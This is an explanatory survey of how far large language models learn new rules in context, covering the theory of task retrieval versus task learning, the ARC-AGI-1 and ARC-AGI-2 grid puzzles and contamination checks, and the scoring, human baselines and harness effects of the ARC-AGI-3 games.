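# How far large language models learn new rules from a few examples in unfamiliar environments

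## What in-context learning is, and when a rule counts as new

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to carry out a task using information in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without any change to its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt often contains a few demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task. For example, a prompt might list five English words with their French translations and end with a sixth English word, which the model translates by continuing the text. Researchers also call a demonstration a "shot", so this is a 5-shot prompt. A prompt with only an instruction is zero-shot.

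People had noticed the ability in OpenAI's GPT-2 model by about 2019, but the term spread with its successor, GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of language tasks, giving it as many demonstrations as its input would hold, typically 10 to 100. On one simple task, removing random symbols from a word, accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and it rose more steeply in larger models.

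The usual method until then was fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, a drawback that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens to long-term memory loss.

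In-context learning and fine-tuning can generalise differently from identical data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name came first, and tested whether a model could give the name when shown the description. Accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on the sentences, but almost perfect when the same sentences were in the prompt. Fine-tuning sometimes generalises better, however. Ghosh and colleagues taught artificial languages to 18 open models both ways, and fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language taught, while the two methods tied on languages that differed from it.

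### From tokens to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic training is to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that this training is enough to produce in-context learning. Training text comes from many kinds of source, and the opening of a document gives evidence of which kind it is, so a model must use earlier tokens to narrow down the source if it is to predict well. They write the training loss as a sum with one term for each position in the text. Each term can fall no lower than the uncertainty that remains about that token given everything before it, and for a statistically stable source this uncertainty cannot grow as the context lengthens. Their proof covers only prompts that resemble the training data,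 so it does not establish what happens with a rule from outside that data.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The running total at a token's position is called its residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

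Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced these parts at work on a prompt of a dozen sentences, with the label "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each unpleasant one. Heads in the middle layers copy the sentence's class, pleasant or unpleasant, into the residual stream at its label. At the end of the prompt, heads in the upper layers match the class of the new sentence against those stored classes and copy out the label that goes with it. (Two components that recur in such accounts are induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function vectors, patterns of internal activity that encode the demonstrated task.)

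All of this happens in one forward pass, a single run through the layers that yields one token. A model can instead write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, known as a chain of thought. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes how to elicit it, either with demonstrations that include the reasoning steps or with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Each written token joins the context for the next pass, so a model that reasons at length can write down a candidate rule, check it against every demonstration and discard it. A single pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to find the rule and apply it. Failure in one pass is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do if it reasoned at length first.

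### Inducing a rule

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular examples and applying it to new cases. Suppose the demonstration is "2 gives 4". Doubling, adding two and squaring all fit. If a second demonstration is "3 gives 6", only doubling still fits of the three, because adding two would give 5 and squaring would give 9. The question "10 gives what?" then tests whether the learner has inferred doubling, because doubling gives 20, adding two gives 12 and squaring gives 100.

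A rule is identifiable when the demonstrations contain enough evidence to single it out from the other rules being considered, so identifiability always depends on what those rules are. For example, doubling turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 6, but so does the formula x² − 3x + 6, which turns 10 into 76 instead of 20. To choose doubling from these two demonstrations, the learner must already prefer simple rules.

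The gaps are easier to miss when a rule has several parts. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a text-game benchmark, gives an example in which a guardian's class and role determine the weapon that defeats it. Suppose the demonstrations show that a large red weapon defeats a ranger who is a prophet, and a short purple one defeats a captain who is a chirurgeon. "Ranger" might then determine the size, the colour, or neither, with "prophet" determining both. To settle this, the demonstrations need to include pairs in which one trait changes while the other stays fixed, and to show every value of each trait at least once. Otherwise, a model may be marked wrong even though it inferred a rule that fits everything in the prompt, or marked right by luck.

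### Retrieving a task or learning one

Even when the examples identify a rule and the model answers correctly, it may not have worked the rule out from them. For example, a prompt might contain film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative". The model might learn how the labels relate to the reviews from these examples, or the examples might only indicate that the task is sentiment classification, which it met many times in training. It would give the same answer to the next review either way. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, distinguish *task retrieval*, in which the model uses examples to pick out a stored task, from *task learning*, in which it uses them to work out a task that was not stored.

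Brown and colleagues had already raised this ambiguity about GPT-3 and saw the possibilities as a spectrum. They thought translation must come from training, while unscrambling words or using a newly defined nonsense word looked more like learning from scratch.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning it by changing the labels in the examples. They tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. In one condition, they assigned the usual labels at random, so the pairing of text and label carried no information and models could succeed only by recognising the task. In another, they replaced the labels with abstract ones such as numbers, using a new random mapping from the original labels for each prompt, so only the pairing could help. With random labels and eight demonstrations, even the smallest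 GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing, but accuracy stayed roughly flat as models and prompts grew. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations, and the largest models, given 32 demonstrations, scored well above their random-label results.

That is decent evidence that large models use the pairing. It is less clear whether they learn a task from it. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may map the pattern back to a concept from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition. For example, "1 means a favourable review" could be a new label for a distinction the model already knew.

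The number of demonstrations also matters, because a test with two may not measure the same ability as a test with fifty. Lin and Lee analysed an ideal predictor whose training tasks come in clusters. A few examples mainly shift its estimate of which cluster the task belongs to, while many examples move its estimate of the rule away from the cluster's centre and towards the actual rule. If early examples point to the wrong cluster, error rises before it falls. The analysis also predicts that misleading labels do little harm in short prompts and more in long ones, which Lin and Lee observed in several large models, including GPT-4.

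Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is really learning. Sewon Min, interviewed for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, holds that a model needs weight updates to gain a genuinely new ability, and that prompts only activate what training put there. Theoretical work offers some support for this view. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, modelled in-context learning as inferring a hidden concept that the demonstrations share. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluded that it is "more about identifying the task than about learning it", at least when the training data is a mixture of tasks.

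Much of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish a rule from the ability to find rules. Training may give a model a general method for fitting a line through points. Given a new prompt, the model can use that method to produce a line that never appeared in training. Min can fairly call the method old, but task learning in Lin and Lee's sense requires only that the line be new.

### What can be new

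A test may be new in some ways and familiar in others. In the "foo" and "bar" prompt, the symbols have a new role, but the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant is familiar. In other tests, the rule itself may be new, such as an arithmetic operation that someone has just made up, or the parts may be familiar and only their combination new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) argues that a model cannot retrieve a task that never occurred whole in training, but might still carry it out as a chain of subtasks that did. The environment may also be new. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study models that predict how an environment will behave. They also distinguish retrieval, which here means recognising a familiar environment, from learning an unfamiliar one.

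Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write a prompt as x₁, h(x₁), …, x_N, h(x_N), x_query, where h is the hidden rule and the model must approximate h(x_query). Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, use this notation to define several shifts between training, demonstrations and test.

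Under *task shift*, the rule h comes from outside the set of rules used in training. For example, someone who has only played card games where the highest card wins faces a task shift when they watch a few rounds of a game where the lowest wins. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies task shift by training on one region of a space of tasks and testing outside it.

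Under *query shift*, x_query comes from a different distribution than the inputs in the demonstrations. For example, a new shop assistant may have seen delivery charges only for parcels of up to five kilos, then have to work out the charge for a forty-kilo parcel.

In *environment shift*, the rule stays the same but the surroundings in which it must be applied change, as when a clerk who files invoices by supplier in one program has to do so in another with different menus. This fits the notation less neatly because it involves acting as well as answering. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of computer and robot tasks, separates environment shift from easier kinds of transfer. It tests an agent in the same situation as the demonstration, then on a new instance in the same environment, and then in a counterpart environment, which may be an application with a different layout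 or a tabletop with a different robot arm.

A change of surroundings can also reveal that the demonstrations fit more than one rule. If the right answer happened to be red in every demonstration, "choose the red one" fits them as well as the intended rule does, and colour is a spurious cue. *In-Context Adaptation* reports that transformers trained by next-token prediction are prone to rely on such cues.

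### How experimenters make sure of it

Whether a rule is new depends on the model's training data, which for large models is too big to check by eye and often secret. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for overlap with their test sets and found that it had little effect on most scores but may have inflated a few.

One remedy is a hidden test set, which the organisers write themselves and keep private, as with part of the ARC collection of grid puzzles. A model can't have memorised the answers, but it may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, so the kind of rule may be familiar even if the particular puzzle is not. Liu and colleagues also wrote their own material and added two controls. They ran the tasks without the rule to see how well a model does by guessing, and they gave each task three versions of the rule that require different behaviour in the same situation,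 so that a fixed habit can satisfy at most one. These controls test whether the behaviour depends on the prompt, but not whether the model retrieved the rule or learned it.

Another way to keep a model from relying on facts it has already seen is to use invented symbols. Lampinen and colleagues took real facts such as "dogs are mammals" and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". On their simpler nonsense datasets, a model without access to the facts scored near chance, a sign that nothing had leaked. But the logic is still familiar, because a syllogism about gruds has the same form as one about dogs. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context performance depends on which tokens make up an artificial language, so a model that fails on invented words may still have found the rule.

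The strictest method is to train a model from scratch on data the experimenter generated, so that every task in its training is known. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) does this with 16 training tasks, each a linear rule. The best strategy for the training objective is pure retrieval, which means treating any prompt as an instance of one of the 16. But partway through training, error on new linear rules dropped close to that of a general solution, and it rose again only as the learner memorised the 16. Memorising and generalising produce different numerical outputs in this setting, so researchers can tell which one the learner is doing. However, Mao and colleagues point out that most such work uses transformers with fewer than six layers, trained directly on inputs and outputs instead of ordinary text, and its conclusions may not carry over to larger models.

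## The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Each puzzle shows typically two to five pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to construct the matching output grid, including its height and width. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, though solvers now get two attempts. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules.

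Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a game such as chess is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with. Such a test needs tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and a full list of the knowledge it assumes. Chollet took his list from research on "core knowledge", the concepts that children acquire very early:

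- Objects: cells that touch or share a colour form an object, which persists even if noise or another object hides part of it. Objects can affect each other by contact.
- Goals: a solver can treat the input and output as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles.
- Numbers: counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities below about ten.
- Geometry: lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside a boundary.

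Solving the puzzles requires no language or knowledge of facts about the world. People wrote most of them by hand, because a test-taker might solve a computer-generated set by working out the program that generated it.

### A worked example

Suppose the first input has three horizontal bars on a black background: a red one two cells long at the top, a blue one four cells long in the middle, and a green one three cells long at the bottom. Only the blue bar remains in the output. The rules "remove the top and bottom bars" and "keep the longest bar" fit this example equally well.

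The second input has four bars, which from top to bottom are blue (five cells long), red (two), yellow (three) and green (four). The output keeps the red and yellow bars. "Keep the longest bar" would have kept the blue one, so that rule is wrong, but "remove the top and bottom bars" still fits. If the test input has five bars, the right answer keeps the middle three.

Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. This allows rules that a person looking at the picture would not think of. For example, if blue is 1, red is 2 and green is 3, then "keep the bar with the lowest number" also fits the first pair.

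### How systems solve the puzzles

In direct prediction, the prompt contains the demonstration pairs and the test input, and the model writes the output grid. This is the simplest form of in-context learning, and for years it worked badly. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a report on that year's competition, lists scores of 5% for GPT-4o and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

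Program search looks for a short computer program that turns every demonstration input into its output. The system generates candidate programs, discards any that get a demonstration wrong, and runs one that remains on the test input. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written grid operations and scored 20%. The number of combinations grows exponentially with program length, so exhaustive search can't find programs for complicated rules. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and debug the most promising ones, and scored 43%.

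Exhaustive search uses no language model, so it involves no in-context learning. Greenblatt's method does involve it, because GPT-4o proposed programs from the examples in its prompt, although ordinary software checked them. Failing a demonstration proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still encode the wrong rule.

Test-time training changes the model's weights for each puzzle. Developers first train a model on many ARC-like puzzles. For each new puzzle, the system makes variants of the demonstration pairs, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and trains the model on them. The modified model then generates the output grid. The best entries of 2024 and 2025 worked this way. This is fine-tuning on a tiny dataset rather than in-context learning, even though the same demonstrations could have been given in a prompt.

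A refinement loop generates an answer, checks it, and uses the result to produce a better one, over and over. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe two such systems that improve a population of candidate rules, one with the rules in plain English and the other in Python. Each round generates many candidates and then tests them on the demonstrations. If the model's weights stay fixed and the feedback comes back through the prompt, the model is learning in context. But the harness, the software around the model, does some of the work, such as deciding which candidates to keep. (Chollet and colleagues use the term more broadly and count test-time training as a refinement loop too.)

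A model can do much of this inside a single response by writing a long chain of thought in which it tests and discards rules. This is in-context learning, because everything the model finds out about the puzzle is in its context. The amount of reasoning varies widely. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle.

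### Scores without a language model

Two very small networks also do surprisingly well. One of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, has about 7 million weights, while GPT-3 has about 25,000 times as many. It keeps a current answer and a set of numbers that serves as working memory. In each step, it updates the working memory several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then revises the answer. It gives its final grid after up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

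CompressARC has 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a simple rule takes less space to describe than a list of unrelated cells. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

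Both networks store what they learn about a puzzle in their weights, so neither is doing in-context learning. Their results also make it hard to treat a moderate ARC score as a sign of general intelligence. Scores from language models with fixed weights are the relevant ones for judging how far in-context learning reaches.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-6.2

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues note in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC score rose only to about 34%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 more than doubled that score. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview version scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The foundation suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought,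 but called this speculation. The version that OpenAI released in 2025 was a different model and scored lower.

The table follows the main results up to November 2026, when ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% and 95.8%.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, direct prediction | 0% | – | – | Chollet and colleagues, 2024 |
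| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | – | $26 | ARC Prize |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – | $4,560 | ARC Prize |
| May 2025 | o3, medium reasoning | 53.0% | 3.0% | – | Chollet and colleagues, 2025 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, test-time training | – | 24.0% | $0.20 | Chollet and colleagues, 2026 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% | $0.81 | Chollet and colleagues, 2026 |
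| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement harness | – | 54% | $31 | Chollet and colleagues, 2026 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | – | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – | ARC Prize |

In May 2025, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores below 5% may come from chance, so o3 had shown no clear ability on the second set. Chollet and colleagues had designed ARC-AGI-2 partly because brute-force program search could solve nearly half of the old hidden puzzles. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into the matching hole. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver can't skip steps. Some puzzles define their own symbols. For example, a rectangle's colour and number of holes together determine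 how to colour every shape with that many holes.

Fourteen months after o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.6 scored above 90%. ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models, since ten of those listed between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%. But not all current models do well on these puzzles. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October 2026, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

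### People and costs

Two people who tried the original hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but these results were not typical. In a later study, people averaged 64% on the somewhat easier public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten online workers assigned to each.

For ARC-AGI-2, the researchers tested 407 people in person and paid a bonus of $5 for each correct puzzle. On the puzzles they kept, people succeeded in 75% of attempts counted by puzzle and 66% counted by test grid. The evaluation sets include only puzzles that at least two people solved. GPT-6.2 is therefore well above the average participant, though it still fails a few puzzles that some people solved. People also take longer on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the next test in the series, gives averages of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1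 and 5 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, while the earlier study measured 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the o3 preview generated about 57 million tokens for each one. The dollar cost depends on which price list is used, and Chollet and colleagues had earlier estimated $200 and $20,000 for the two settings. By comparison, ARC Prize has paid people about $5 per puzzle. Model costs soon fell, and in 2025 The Decoder reported that GPT-5 scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.51 per puzzle. Extra computation can still raise scores substantially. The harness in the table, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points but cost 38 times as much.

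### How new are the puzzles?

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are public, and developers train on them. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published the score. Developers also generate their own puzzles. One synthetic collection has 400,000, and a program called Re-ARC can produce endless new grids for the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet's 2019 guidelines warned against tasks for which people can generate new data at will. The essay *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* argues that the 2024 results defeated the purpose of the test because they relied on extra fine-tuning data and large numbers of candidate answers.

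The final tests use hidden puzzles. Competition entries run offline on a private set, so nobody can look up the answers or send the puzzles out. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set, because the puzzles have to pass through the companies' servers. It has never published this set, but some of its puzzles could have leaked. Chollet meant the public puzzles partly as training material, from which systems could acquire the core knowledge that people already have.

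However, the hidden puzzles may still resemble the public ones, and Chollet and colleagues say in their report on the 2025 competition that this is now a real problem. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. Chollet and colleagues think this helps models solve the puzzles but can't say by how much.

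*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each checked by hand. The puzzles build on ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models averaged 54% on the original set, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new one. Some of that gap may exist because the models saw the original puzzles in training, and some is probably due to difficulty, because the new puzzles differ in other ways. For example, the new counting puzzles put the answer in stripes on top of the input grid, whereas the old ones usually used separate bars.

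*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models rely on familiar digits by replacing the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&". Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Only the symbols changed, so a solver whose grasp of the rules didn't depend on the notation would have scored the same. GPT-5.2 still kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, and the drop may not come from training on ARC, since models may handle digits better than punctuation in general.

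High ARC scores are good evidence that a model can find a specific rule it has not seen when the format and the kinds of operation are familiar, but much weaker evidence that it can find rules of an unfamiliar kind.

### Right grids from the wrong rule

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule, as the first pair of bars showed. To check for this, Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to state their rule along with each answer on 480 ConceptARC test grids. They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with all the demonstrations, or incorrect. They also had rules that people had written for the same puzzles.

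OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, slightly more than the human average of 73%. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. The proportion was about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This rule fit every demonstration and happened to give the right answer.

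In another puzzle, which resembled the bars above, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule also fit the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong grid.

The rule a model states may not be how it reached its answer. The researchers checked this by comparing the rules with the grids, which matched in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The human figure is less certain because the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the human share to about 9%, still far below o3's. People also saw pictures while the models read digits, which may explain part of the difference.

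Beger and colleagues do not consider an unintended rule incorrect if it fits all the demonstrations. The demonstrations identify the intended rule only for a solver that already prefers simple rules about objects, which is why Chollet listed his assumptions. An unintended rule can still lead to a wrong grid. For 52% of the grids that o3 got wrong, it gave a rule that fit every demonstration but was not the intended one. In those cases, o3 could find a pattern but had trouble choosing between the patterns that fit.

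With images instead of digits, the problem was partly reversed, because o3 sometimes found the intended rule but failed to draw the answer. Even with access to Python, it produced only 29% of the grids correctly but gave the intended rule for 40% of them. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of the rules.

These three models are from 2025, and stronger models released since then may choose better rules. ConceptARC puzzles are also simpler than those in ARC-AGI-2, so shortcuts may work on them more often. The clearest later evidence is from Mondorf and colleagues, who gave each new puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right and solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but solved all ten in only 23%. This suggests that it often had a partial rule, or a correct one that it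 applied unreliably. But if its correct answers had been spread at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably did have the general rule for some of them.

To look for signs of what the model had abstracted, Mondorf and colleagues also recorded its internal activity just after it had read the third demonstration. In the middle layers, activity was more similar for two puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two that did not in 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely changed this. The result is consistent with the model building new rules from operations it already knows, but they did not test whether it uses these patterns to produce its answers.

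Three demonstrations may be too few to rule out the shortcuts. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 18 million weights from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles, and it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, that rose to 58%.

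## The ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Unlike the grid puzzles, the games come with no examples and no stated objective. A player sees a picture and a few unexplained controls, and has to try the controls to find out what they do and what counts as winning. Players in effect create their own examples, since each action shows them how the game responds, but they learn little from a badly chosen action.

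The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones. Language models receive each screen as text, along with a short prompt telling them that they are playing a game and should win.

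The designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report, they ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked pairs of games, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Only 25 games are public. Most of the hidden ones use different mechanics, because ARC Prize had concluded that the hidden grid puzzles were too much like the public ones.

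### Four abilities

ARC Prize divides the task into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In the public game cd82, for example, the player controls a container that can turn and dip into paint, and wins by reproducing a pattern shown in the top left corner. Exploration is pressing the keys and seeing that one turns the container and another dips it. Modelling is working out how the two effects combine, so the player can predict where the paint will go. Goal-setting is realising that the pattern in the corner is the target. Planning and execution is choosing a sequence of turns and dips that produces the pattern, carrying it out, and changing the plan if the result is wrong.

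Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had seen both effects by its sixth action in cd82, but never connected them to the pattern and scored 0%. This example comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 160 recorded runs by two models that scored below 1% overall. In the most common failure, as in this example, the models noticed what an action did but did not turn it into a rule for the whole game. They also mistook games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games.

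Some models won a level with the wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The game was actually about matching shapes and pushing them, but either rule was good enough to win the first level. Opus kept using the wrong rule in the second level and got stuck. The grid puzzles have the same identifiability problem, but in a game the player can run another test when two rules seem to fit.

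### How the scoring works

Agents score well by finishing levels in few actions compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between them. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, the score for that level is

(min(1.15, h/a))²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. With 100 actions it would score 1%, although ARC Prize stops runs at five times the baseline to save money. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trying everything until something works.

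Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never finishes the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An agent that matched the baseline on the first level of every such game but finished no other levels would score about 7%.

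The ratio can go slightly above 1, so a fast level can make up for a slow one. But a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so an agent must finish every level of every game to score 100% overall.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, which ARC Prize later rounded to about 500. They came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and had one attempt at each game they played. The organisers did not tell them that the games were a test for AI.

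About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. But on the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 individual attempts (42%) were successful. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but changed this because one lucky run could set the standard. People who never finished a level don't count towards its baseline, so an agent that scores 100% matches a typical successful player, who does better than a typical player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the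 average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The *standard harness* is the same for every company's models and does little besides pass on screens and actions. A model keeps the notes it writes in its replies but loses its private chain of thought after each move. The *provider adapter* uses memory features that the model's developer built for general use. It preserves the private chain of thought and replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long (called compaction).

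At the launch in March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% and beat five public games that no model had beaten before (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2, scored 100% in November, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this run used an adapter. With the standard harness, the same model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

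| Date | Model | Harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Standard | 70.3% | Mowshowitz |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Provider adapter | 100% | Faisal |

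All these scores are from hidden games. Even with only the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to above 70% in eight months, so better memory features can't explain most of the progress since March.

### Why memory matters so much

In July, OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5.6 model had scored only 7.8% and traced much of the problem to the loss of the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time.

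The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 40 screens. Astra's run of one game went past 700 screens. In a run that long, a model loses the early levels unless it wrote the important parts down, even though the later levels depend on mechanics introduced in the early ones.

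When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and switched on compaction, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.16% because OpenAI used the public games, on which GPT-5.6 also did better with the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compares the two scores.

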